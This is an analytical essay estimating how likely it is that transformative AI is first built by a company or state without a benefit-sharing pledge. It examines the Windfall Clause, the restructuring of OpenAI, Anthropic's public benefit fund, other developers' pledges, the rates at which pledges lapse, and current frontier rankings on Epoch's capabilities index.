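# How likely it is that transformative AI is first reached by a developer or state with no benefit-sharing pledge

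## What the question asks and how to estimate an answer

AI developers and governments are competing to build more capable systems, and nobody knows which of them will be first to build one powerful enough to transform the world economy. The winner may get an enormous share of the wealth that follows. A *benefit-sharing pledge* is a promise by a company or state, made before anyone knows who will win, to give others part of the gains from very powerful AI. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) uses "benefit-sharing" more broadly, to include technology transfer and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Here the term covers only pledges to share the gains themselves.

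A benefit-sharing pledge binds only the party that made it, so if another party reaches transformative AI first, the pledge does nothing for the people it was meant to help. The question is how likely it is that transformative AI is first reached by an *uncommitted actor*, a company or state with no pledge in force at that time. Nobody can measure this probability, so an estimate has to combine several parts, each open to argument. Keeping the parts separate lets a reader who disagrees with one number change it and see how far the answer moves.

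The *frontier* is the set of most capable AI models at a given date. *Compute* is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models, which in practice means very large numbers of specialised chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, ranks compute as the most important ingredient of AI development. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so that anyone with the hardware can run it, modify it or remove its safeguards. The developer of such a model can pledge to share its own profits, but it has no control over the profits of others who download the model.

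### Why anyone would promise in advance

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that before advanced AI arrives, most parties should prefer a scheme that redistributes some of the winnings. Nobody is sure when it will arrive, where, or who will build it, and most people value an extra dollar less the richer they already are. The scheme works like insurance. Two neighbours will agree to share the cost of a fire while neither house is burning, but once one house is alight, the other neighbour has no selfish reason to sign. The paper borrows the phrase "veil of ignorance" from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it.

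*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which two powers each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both powers value each tenfold increase in resources equally, so their utility is the base-10 logarithm of what they hold. The winner's utility is then 4 and the loser's is 0. The gamble has an average utility of 2, the same as holding 100 units for certain. An agreement to split the resources evenly would guarantee each side 5,000 units, which is far more, so both should sign it.

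The gains from a sharing agreement shrink as it becomes clearer who will win. A side with probability *p* of winning will agree only if it gets at least 10^(4*p) units. At even odds, satisfying both sides takes 200 units and leaves a surplus of 9,800 to divide. When one side's chance reaches 90%, the surplus is 6,016, and at 99% it is 879. The favourite will accept an even split only while its chance stays below about 92%. Once the result is known, the winner has no selfish reason to accept any split.

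This result depends heavily on the logarithm. A party that valued every unit equally would value the original gamble at 5,000.5 units and turn down the 5,000. States and individuals may well be as averse to risk as Forethought supposes. A company whose shareholders can spread their money over several rivals is probably less so, and needs other reasons to sign as well. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report proposing that AI firms bind themselves to donate a rising share of any extreme profits, lists goodwill with customers, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation or expropriation. An early promise is also cheap. In a shorter 2019 paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues considered a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. Under their illustrative formula, a firm with those earnings would owe about $488 billion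 annually. They put the expected cost, seen from 2019, at about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They therefore want the clause in force before any firm has a serious prospect of such profits.

Another argument rests on fairness and does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a dangerous transition to advanced AI would put everyone on Earth at risk, including people who have never heard of the technology, and that those who bear the risk have a claim on the proceeds.

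The two-party deal loses most of its value to the signatories, A and B, if a third developer, C, who has signed nothing, has even a 10% chance of winning. In that case A and B have a 45% chance each. If either of them wins, both hold 5,000 units. If C wins, A and B hold 1 unit each and C owes them nothing. On the same logarithmic scale, the deal is now worth about 2,130 units to each signatory, down from 5,000. If all three developers have an equal one-third chance, it is worth about 290. Signing is still better than not signing, because without a deal the gamble is worth about 63 units in the first case and 22 in the second.

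*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes an even more fragile design, a clause that takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so that no firm need fear being the only one to give its winnings away. The paper is mainly about safety. In its model, each firm chooses how careful to be, care slows it down, and the fastest firm wins. The winner's level of safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by how much firms dislike losing, up to a maximum of full safety. Sharing the prize makes losing less bad, so the leader can be more careful. If the winner gives away half the prize, and firms regard those donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the effective dislike of losing falls to 0.625 of its former level and safety rises by 60%, unless it reaches the maximum first. These results assume that every firm has signed. If C hasn't, the clause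 never takes effect, even if A wins.

A signature does little to settle whether the winner would share the benefits, so any estimate has to account for how likely the winner is to keep its pledge. Forethought thinks a party confident of taking nearly everything would have a strong reason to defect, and that reputation and sanctions would not stop it. Bova and colleagues are more optimistic because, in their model, firms that learn each other's capabilities rarely want to withdraw. But the model compares a world where everyone has signed with one where nobody has, before anyone has won. It does not test whether a firm would withdraw after winning. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 report that such a firm would be among the most powerful agents in the world and might evade its pledge, defeat it in court, or bribe and threaten the people meant to enforce it.

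### What counts as transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky roughly defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The category is intentionally loose and could include systems that fall short of both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain. A system that could only do science would still be transformative if it sped up technology the way the industrial revolution did.

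The rough definition leaves room for dispute. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered it misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions, finds it far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. The definition is also hard to use for estimating who gets there first, because that estimate needs an event with a date, and historians recognise a revolution afterwards.

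Karnofsky's second, more detailed definition helps with that. It has three alternative conditions:

- AI that can perform all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

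The jobs condition is the easiest to put a date on, because it depends on what a system can do and not on how historians later judge it. Karnofsky thought anything that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other.

The less a system must do to count as transformative, the sooner the first one would arrive and the less time other developers would have to overtake today's leaders. Anthropic writes that it expects transformative systems by 2028. The company has an interest in being believed, but if its forecast is even roughly right, it matters a great deal which developers lead now.

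### What "first" means

"First" sounds like a matter of fact and conceals at least three choices.

A company can have a model for months before releasing it, and may first release it to only some users. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and a ranking of publicly available models would have omitted it. If "first" means first to release, a cautious leader can lose to a rival that releases a weaker system sooner, and developers of open-weight models have a better chance of being first because they routinely publish their models. If "first" means first to possess, a developer that keeps its system secret still counts, though it is harder to identify.

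There may also be no single winner. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. Bostrom and colleagues take seriously some scenarios in which the first mover gains a decisive advantage and determines everything afterwards. The companies may believe something closer to the latter, since a model of AI competition described by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy assumes that firms see enormous value in reaching AGI first. Suppose two developers reach transformative AI within three months of each other, and each independently has a 50% chance of being under a pledge that is still in force. The chance that the earlier one is uncommitted is 50%, but the chance that at least one is uncommitted is 75%. The second figure is the relevant one for anyone worried about any large fortune not being covered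 by a pledge.

Reaching transformative AI first does not guarantee control of the gains. Anthropic argues that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by adopting them faster and selling them more widely. Competition could also reduce the winner's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues treat annual profits of about 1% of gross world product as a windfall, and their illustrative formula requires no payment on profits below 0.1%. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% that year. A developer with a valid pledge could therefore build transformative AI and owe nothing under such a formula if competition kept its profits below 0.1%.

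The estimate uses the narrowest workable reading. The first actor is the one that earliest possesses a system meeting Karnofsky's detailed definition, whether or not it has released the system and even if others follow within months. This reading picks out one event with one winner, so the probabilities add up to one. It also picks out the moment when uncertainty about the winner ends and a pledge starts to require its maker to give something up. However, it can overstate the value of pledges, because it counts a committed winner as a success even if the gains are spread among companies that promised nothing. A reader who cares mainly about the money can replace each actor's chance of being first with its expected share of the gains and keep the same arithmetic.

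"Actor" also needs a definition. O'Keefe and colleagues use "firm" to cover nations, universities and groups of researchers as well as corporations. If a government takes control of a company before the company reaches transformative AI, the government is the actor, and the company's pledge counts only if the government keeps it.

### The formula

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that actor *i* is first, and let *c*ᵢ be the probability that, if it is first, a live pledge then binds it. The *coverage rate* is the probability that whoever comes first is under a live pledge:

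coverage rate = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ

The probability that the winner has made no benefit-sharing pledge is one minus the coverage rate. The list of actors must be complete, so it usually needs an entry for "somebody else".

In an invented example, Alder is a leading company with a fairly solid pledge, Birch is a rival with a vague one, and Cedar is a state programme that has made no pledge.

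| Actor | Chance of being first (*p*) | Chance a live pledge binds it (*c*) | Contribution (*p* × *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Birch | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Cedar | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.49 |

Coverage is 49%, so the chance of an uncommitted winner is 51%, even though the favourite has a good pledge and two of the three actors have promised something. If Birch made its promise as firm as Alder's, coverage would rise to 64%. If ten percentage points of winning probability moved from Alder to Cedar, coverage would fall to 41%.

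It is easy to forget the condition "if it is first" in *c*ᵢ. The condition matters because winning gives an actor both the motive and the means to escape its pledge. If Alder's pledge looks 80% secure today but would have only a 50% chance of holding if Alder won, the right entry is 0.50, and coverage drops to 34%.

The two columns are also not independent. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors will prefer firms that have not signed a pledge, because those firms can offer higher returns. If so, signing would lower a firm's chance of reaching transformative AI first. They suggest paying the windfall in shares, so that a signatory could still sell new investors stock with a prior claim on the profits, but they admit that the incentives need more careful study. They also observe that managers with duties to shareholders should be less willing to sign as a windfall looks more likely. Because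 of both effects, the actors with the best chances tend to have the weakest pledges, so filling in the *c* column from an industry-wide average will give an estimate that is too optimistic.

The formula does not account for the size of a pledge, so a promise of 1% counts the same as a promise of 50%. This is more defensible than it looks, since Bostrom and colleagues argue that in a vastly richer world the difference between giving 0.1% and giving nothing could matter far more than the difference between 0.1% and 10%. But the estimate does need to distinguish pledges by firmness, with a separate *c* column and coverage rate for a public statement of intent, a block of shares reserved for public benefit, and a binding formula for extreme profits.

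Filling in the table with real actors takes six steps. The first is to grade the existing pledges, which gives the *c* column. The second, which begins the *p* column, is to measure who leads the frontier today and by how much. The third is to allow for turnover, since today's leader may not be leading when transformative AI is reached. The fourth is to estimate the chance that a Chinese developer gets there first, and the fifth is to do the same for state programmes, including the possibility that a government takes over the leading company. The last is to multiply the columns, add up the products, and vary the inputs to see which ones the answer depends on.

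## Which developers have made pledges and how firmly they are held

The strictest benefit-sharing pledge that anyone has worked out in detail is the Windfall Clause, which makes it a good yardstick for the promises companies have made. A company that signs it accepts a schedule of payments that works like income tax. What the company owes each year depends on its profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in that year. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these bands as an illustration:

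| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

A company whose profit equals 2% of gross world product would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%. That adds up to 0.209% of gross world product, about a tenth of the company's profit. If its profit were ten times as large, it would owe about a third of it.

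When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm that earned enough to reach the second band, and they found no firm in history that had reached the third. The 1% rate in the second band is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues included it so that a signatory would get used to paying while the sums were small, and would find it harder to argue in court later that it had never meant the promise seriously.

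No AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, has been researching a Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on Earth would hold a share. The fund may therefore exist before it has any donors.

The legal argument for the windfall clause helps to explain why nobody has signed one. Directors of an ordinary American company must act in its interests, and a promise to give away up to half of its marginal profits hardly seems to do that. In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. For example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. The grant was reasonable when it was made, even though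 it looks absurd in hindsight. A windfall clause can be defended in the same way while a windfall remains unlikely. The paper's expected cost of about $649 million assumed a 1% chance of a windfall. At a 25% chance, the same calculation gives $16 billion, which directors would find much harder to justify. The defence is therefore weakest for the companies most likely to earn a windfall, whose signatures would matter most.

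Investors are a second obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested winning them over with a prior claim on profits. Critics doubt this would work, because a prior claim is valuable when money runs short, whereas the clause costs investors money only when the company is flourishing. This objection looks right, because a rival that has signed nothing still offers a better return if it flourishes, which is the outcome AI investors are hoping for.

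Others ask why governments shouldn't tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a tax might be better overall, but argue that the clause needs the consent of one company rather than a political majority, and that it can pay people outside the company's home country.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has had pledges of all three grades at one time or another. In its 2018 charter, it promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of everyone and declared that its primary duty was to humanity. The charter is a stated intention that specifies no amount or recipient.

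In 2019, the company, then a non-profit, made a much firmer commitment when it created a "capped-profit" arm to raise money. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and returns above the caps would go to the non-profit. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the arrangement as similar to one possible variant of their clause. It meets the definition of a windfall formula reasonably well, because the non-profit's share would have risen with the company's success.

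OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but gives no figure. If transformative AI arrives in 2030 and the test comes in 2040, the Foundation would wait a decade for the additional shares.

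OpenAI's restructuring made its pledge more generous if the company does merely well, but much less generous if it transforms the world economy. Let *C* be the most that all the capped investors together could receive, and *V* the total that the company ever pays out to its owners. Under the old structure, the non-profit would have received nothing until the investors had reached their caps, and a total of *V* − *C* once they had. Under the new one, it receives 0.26*V*, ignoring the warrant and any later sales of shares. The two amounts are equal when *V* is about 1.35 times *C*, and below that point the new structure gives the non-profit more. If *V* were ten times *C*, the non-profit would receive 26% of the total, compared with 90% under the old structure.

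The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that OpenAI's non-profit had held the bulk of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and gave most of them up for a minority stake.

OpenAI defended the change by writing that its founders had not foreseen needing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute. It argued that the new structure would let it raise that money, and that the non-profit's resources would grow along with the company. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, added that the non-profit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The argument has some merit, because a pledge is worth nothing if the company drops out of the race. A company can therefore lower its promised share and still raise the expected gift, if the cut improves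 its chance of winning by enough. But the argument sets no lower limit on the share, and would equally justify a cut from 26% to 10% if investors asked for one.

Because OpenAI had been a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had power over its restructuring, and they extracted 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, thinks the most important is a duty on directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also lists a veto for the non-profit over new model releases, and reports doubts about how well the safeguards will work. These two concessions deal with safety and control, and don't set how much of the gains the public gets.

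The Foundation's control of the company also does not guarantee that it will keep its stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special Class N share lets the Foundation control the board even if it sells the whole 26%. New share issues can also shrink the stake even if the Foundation sells nothing. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged total and the Foundation bought none, its stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%.

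Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued unsuccessfully to return it to its former non-profit structure. The jury found that he had sued too late, according to the law firm Cravath (2026). The case is therefore little evidence of whether a court would enforce a promise like OpenAI's if someone sued in time.

OpenAI has reserved shares for public benefit, but the Foundation has so far given away very little of what it holds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, or 0.025% of its year-end interests in the company. This is weak evidence of how the Foundation will behave, because the restructuring had closed only two months before the end of the year. The Foundation also started out with a $25 billion commitment to charitable work.

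Some of the gains from OpenAI's models will also go to Microsoft, which is outside the pledge. Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's shares and, as Fortune (2025) reported, access to its technology through 2032, including any AGI models. Microsoft could earn large profits from a system that OpenAI built, and the Foundation would have no claim on them.

### Anthropic

Anthropic announced its pledge on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. The company said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in its May 2026 funding round, that stake would be worth about $48 billion. According to Sultan and Shah in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, the fund would receive a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value, at the board's discretion. Anthropic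 has not disclosed the baseline for measuring that rise.

How large the fund could become depends on what "every 50%" means. Anthropic presumably means that each step requires the value to rise by half from the previous step. A company that grew tenfold would then pass five steps, and the fund would hold 15%. After hundredfold growth, it would hold 27%. If each step is instead half of the original baseline, the fund would hold 41% after tenfold growth and be due 100% after about 25-fold growth.

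On paper, this is close to a windfall formula, since the public's share rises with the company's success. It falls short of that grade because the board can choose to add nothing at every step without breaking a promise.

The fund will also be less independent than the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic will wholly own it as a limited liability company, and so will control the shares until the fund gives them away. This makes it important who controls Anthropic. Financial Express reports from the company's revised prospectus that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Founder LLC, a separate company that belongs to seven of the co-founders, holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven can direct those votes.

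Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so the directors they choose may be more willing to hand over the extra 2% than directors who answer to ordinary investors. If the 5% goes to a general stockholder vote now that the company is public, the founders can approve it by themselves. Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of its share offering on 20 November, but no approval seems to have been reported by early December, so the set-aside is still only a promise.

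Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, but its new public benefit fund accounts for only five of those 20 percentage points. Most of the rest comes from promises by individuals. Fortune (2026) reports that the seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes a programme in which staff pledge shares and the company matches them. About half of the employees take part.

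The founders' pledges are potentially larger than the fund. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings after the offering, about 1.68 billion shares in total, including some options and shares they have yet to receive. At the offering price of $83, those are worth roughly $139 billion, and 80% of that is $111 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* also reports the 80% pledge, but neither it nor Fortune's account mentions a contract or penalty that would hold the founders to it. Unless one exists, the pledges are stated intentions that the founders can change.

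Shares already given to charity are much safer than shares that have only been promised. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes about 4.6 million shares on behalf of donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors can suggest where the money goes but cannot take it back. Those shares were worth around $380 million at the offering price, a small fraction of what the founders have promised.

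Critics focus on how little Anthropic has specified. In an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, the AI researcher Gary Marcus accuses the company of "playing games" by seeking public favour while keeping control. Brian Mittendorf, who teaches accounting at Ohio State University, says the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". An American charitable foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, while a limited liability company doesn't have to and can disclose less.

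Anthropic answers that it wants the flexibility to pay "specific populations" directly, and Mittendorf agrees that a limited liability company can make payments to individuals that an ordinary charity could not. If AI puts large numbers of people out of work, paying them may well be the best use of the money. But direct payments don't require the company to keep the baseline secret or leave the extra shares to the board's discretion. Anthropic has promised details of the fund's governance and thresholds in the coming months, which could justify a higher grade for the pledge or confirm the critics' view of it.

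### Musk, Google, Meta and the rest

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Musk wrote that in 2027 he would give "every kid in America" a share of SpaceX, which develops the Grok AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* values the gift at close to $11 billion, based on about 73 million children. At the price and valuation of SpaceX's stock market debut, that is a little over half a percent of the company. Musk called the gift "the first of many" but gave no further details, according to The National. The gift is a stated intention, and its beneficiaries would all live in one country.

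Google committed 1% of its profits and equity to philanthropy in 2005, long before anyone there was planning for transformative AI. It does not target AI profits, and the percentage does not rise as the company earns more. A generous reader could still count it as a stated intention, because 1% of the wealth from transformative AI would be a lot of money.

Meta has no comparable pledge in this record, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does. In 2015, he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, to an organisation they control. The promise is not specific to AI. Like the Anthropic founders' pledge, it commits individuals to give away their own holdings and does not affect what other shareholders receive. Anyone who counts the 80% pledges in Anthropic's favour should probably give Meta some credit for this one.

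The estimate assumes that Microsoft and Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have made no pledge. This is a starting assumption, not based on a search of their corporate documents, and evidence of a pledge would change it. Several Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, but doing so does not commit them to share any profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues cite the Asilomar AI Principles, which include "shared prosperity" and have the support of leading researchers at Google, OpenAI and Facebook, but those researchers' support does not commit their employers. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would hold stakes across many companies, but this is a proposal for government policy and does not add to what OpenAI itself has promised.

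### Coverage by grade

| Developer | Stated intention | Equity set-aside | Windfall formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes: the 2018 charter | Yes: 26% of shares at closing, plus a warrant | No: OpenAI abolished its profit caps in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Yes: the 5% fund and the founders' 80% pledges | Pending: no stockholder approval reported | No: the 2% steps are at the board's discretion |
| SpaceX | Yes: one share for each American child | No | No |
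| Google | Arguable: 1% for philanthropy, unrelated to AI | None assumed | None assumed |
| Meta | Arguable: Zuckerberg's personal 99% pledge | None assumed | None assumed |
| Microsoft | None assumed | None assumed | None assumed |
| Chinese laboratories | None assumed | None assumed | None assumed |

By the loosest grade, three American developers have made a pledge, or five if the older philanthropic promises count. By the middle grade, only OpenAI has a pledge in place, and Anthropic would join it if its stockholders approve the fund. By the strictest grade, perhaps no developer has made one. The only arguable case is OpenAI's warrant, which raises the public's share once, by an undisclosed amount, after extreme success. That is too little to call a formula, though someone who knew the warrant's terms might reasonably disagree.

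The coverage rate therefore depends first on which grade of pledge the reader counts. If a public promise is enough, several of the likely winners can have a *c* well above zero, but if only a binding formula counts, *c* should be zero or nearly zero in every row, so it makes no difference who leads.

### How a pledge stops binding

Transformative AI may be years away, and a pledge has to last until it arrives. OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case of a developer rewriting its own terms. OpenAI removed its caps on investors' profits after about six and a half years, while it was growing quickly and before any investor could plausibly have reached them.

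The second case is a safety pledge that Anthropic made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets conditions on the company's own work. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A respectable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a rival a few weeks behind carries on, the main effect may be that the rival reaches transformative AI first.

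That promise had nothing to do with sharing money, so it is only indirect evidence about benefit-sharing pledges. But both companies were responding to competition. OpenAI needed capital to keep up, Anthropic did not want to stop alone, and both pressures will probably grow as transformative AI gets closer. Both companies made their changes openly, though, and OpenAI left a very large stake in charitable ownership. Terms can also improve, as they did when Anthropic announced its fund eight months after dropping the pause.

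A pledge can fail in several other ways, the simplest being revocation. Musk could decide not to give away the shares, the Anthropic founders could keep their wealth, and no reported term would stop them. A board with discretion could withhold benefits without revoking its pledge.

Restructuring takes more effort, and how much depends on who has the right to object. OpenAI had to negotiate with two attorneys general because a charity's assets were at stake. Anthropic's fund will belong to Anthropic, so public officials would probably have much less reason to intervene if the company changed the fund's purpose or took the shares back.

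A signatory might try to avoid its pledge through a merger or by selling its AI business to a company that has signed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues have a good partial answer, which is to count the sale price as profit so that the clause applies to it too. Suppose the business is worth $3 trillion and the clause will take two-thirds of that, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. If they sell to a non-signatory for $2 trillion, the clause takes two-thirds of the price and they keep only $0.67 trillion. They would be better off selling only at a price above $3 trillion, and the public would then receive more as well.

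The answer assumes that buyer and seller both know what the business is worth. Will Greenman, in an online discussion of the clause, imagines a shareholder who believes, as few others do, that one of the company's units has a 30% chance of triggering the payments soon. If that shareholder could get the unit out of the company early, the price would be low and the beneficiaries would struggle to prove their loss. An equity set-aside has the same weakness, because its holder gets a share of the sale price but loses its claim on the business's later earnings.

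A pledge also binds only the legal entity that made it, and much of the ability to build advanced AI belongs to a few hundred people who can resign. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, when OpenAI's profit caps were in force, and started a company that was not subject to those caps and owed nothing to OpenAI's non-profit. Anthropic is now one of OpenAI's closest rivals.

### What a yearly lapse rate implies

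If a pledge has a fixed chance *r* of lapsing each year, the chance that it still holds after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. At a 10% yearly risk, the chance that it still holds after three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

| Yearly lapse rate | Alive after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
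| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

The record is too short to establish the annual rate at which pledges lapse, but it suggests a range. OpenAI's caps lasted about 6.6 years and Anthropic's pause commitment about 2.4, which makes two lapses in nine combined years, or 22% a year. That figure is too high, because these two pledges were counted only because they lapsed. Adding OpenAI's charter, the Google commitment of 2005 and Zuckerberg's pledge of 2015, and assuming all three are still in force, gives two lapses in about 50 combined years, or 4% a year. That figure is probably too low, because none of the three has yet required anyone to give up a fortune from transformative AI. A rate of 10% a year is a reasonable middle value, but it is very uncertain.

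A constant rate is also a simplification. If the pressure to abandon a pledge grows as transformative AI gets closer, most of the risk falls shortly before it arrives. A pledge with a 5% risk of being abandoned in each of the first two years and a 30% risk in a third, more competitive year has a 63% chance of lasting all three.

For the *c* column, a pledge must last until its maker wins, and the winner must then honour it when that means giving up the most. Suppose a pledge has a 73% chance of lasting three years and a 70% chance of holding after its maker wins. Its *c* is 0.73 × 0.70, or about 0.51. The 70% is a guess, and probably too high for a promise that its maker can withdraw at will. On these numbers, even a leader with a real pledge today has only about an even chance of honouring it after winning.

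## How concentrated the frontier is today

OpenAI and Anthropic have made the firmest benefit-sharing pledges, so it matters how likely they are to reach transformative AI first. This section starts with who leads now, by how much, and what resources each company has to stay ahead.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single test can't rank AI models for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests, known as benchmarks, into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In mid-2026 it was using 41 benchmarks.

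The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The score a model should get on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch's example compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

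Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together from published scores. This works because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The scale is arbitrary, so only the gaps between models are meaningful. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is a little under four weeks of progress. When the index was new, Epoch AI also found that a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

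Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers worked on it. But Epoch has full rights over the index itself, which places Google only third.

The index's gaps matter more than its funding. A highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its field. Developers can also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Companies may publish only their flattering results, which Epoch tries to offset by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. The index also leaves out cost, although Karnofsky's jobs condition requires AI to do the work at roughly human cost.

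A clear lead on the index can also disappear in practical work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, and neither was reliably good enough. Yet Epoch's benchmark scores imply a 99% probability that Astra is the more capable model. Eleven tasks with one attempt each is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to read much into a gap of three points.

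### Who leads

Anthropic had the highest score in November 2026. Its Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

| Company | Model | ECI score | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 9 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | Early September 2026 |
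| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 13 October 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154 | 9 July 2026 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok 4.5 | 154 | 8 July 2026 |

As of July, Meta and SpaceX both scored about eight points below the best released model. The frontier had passed their level in December 2025, so they were about seven months behind. Either company may have narrowed the gap since July.

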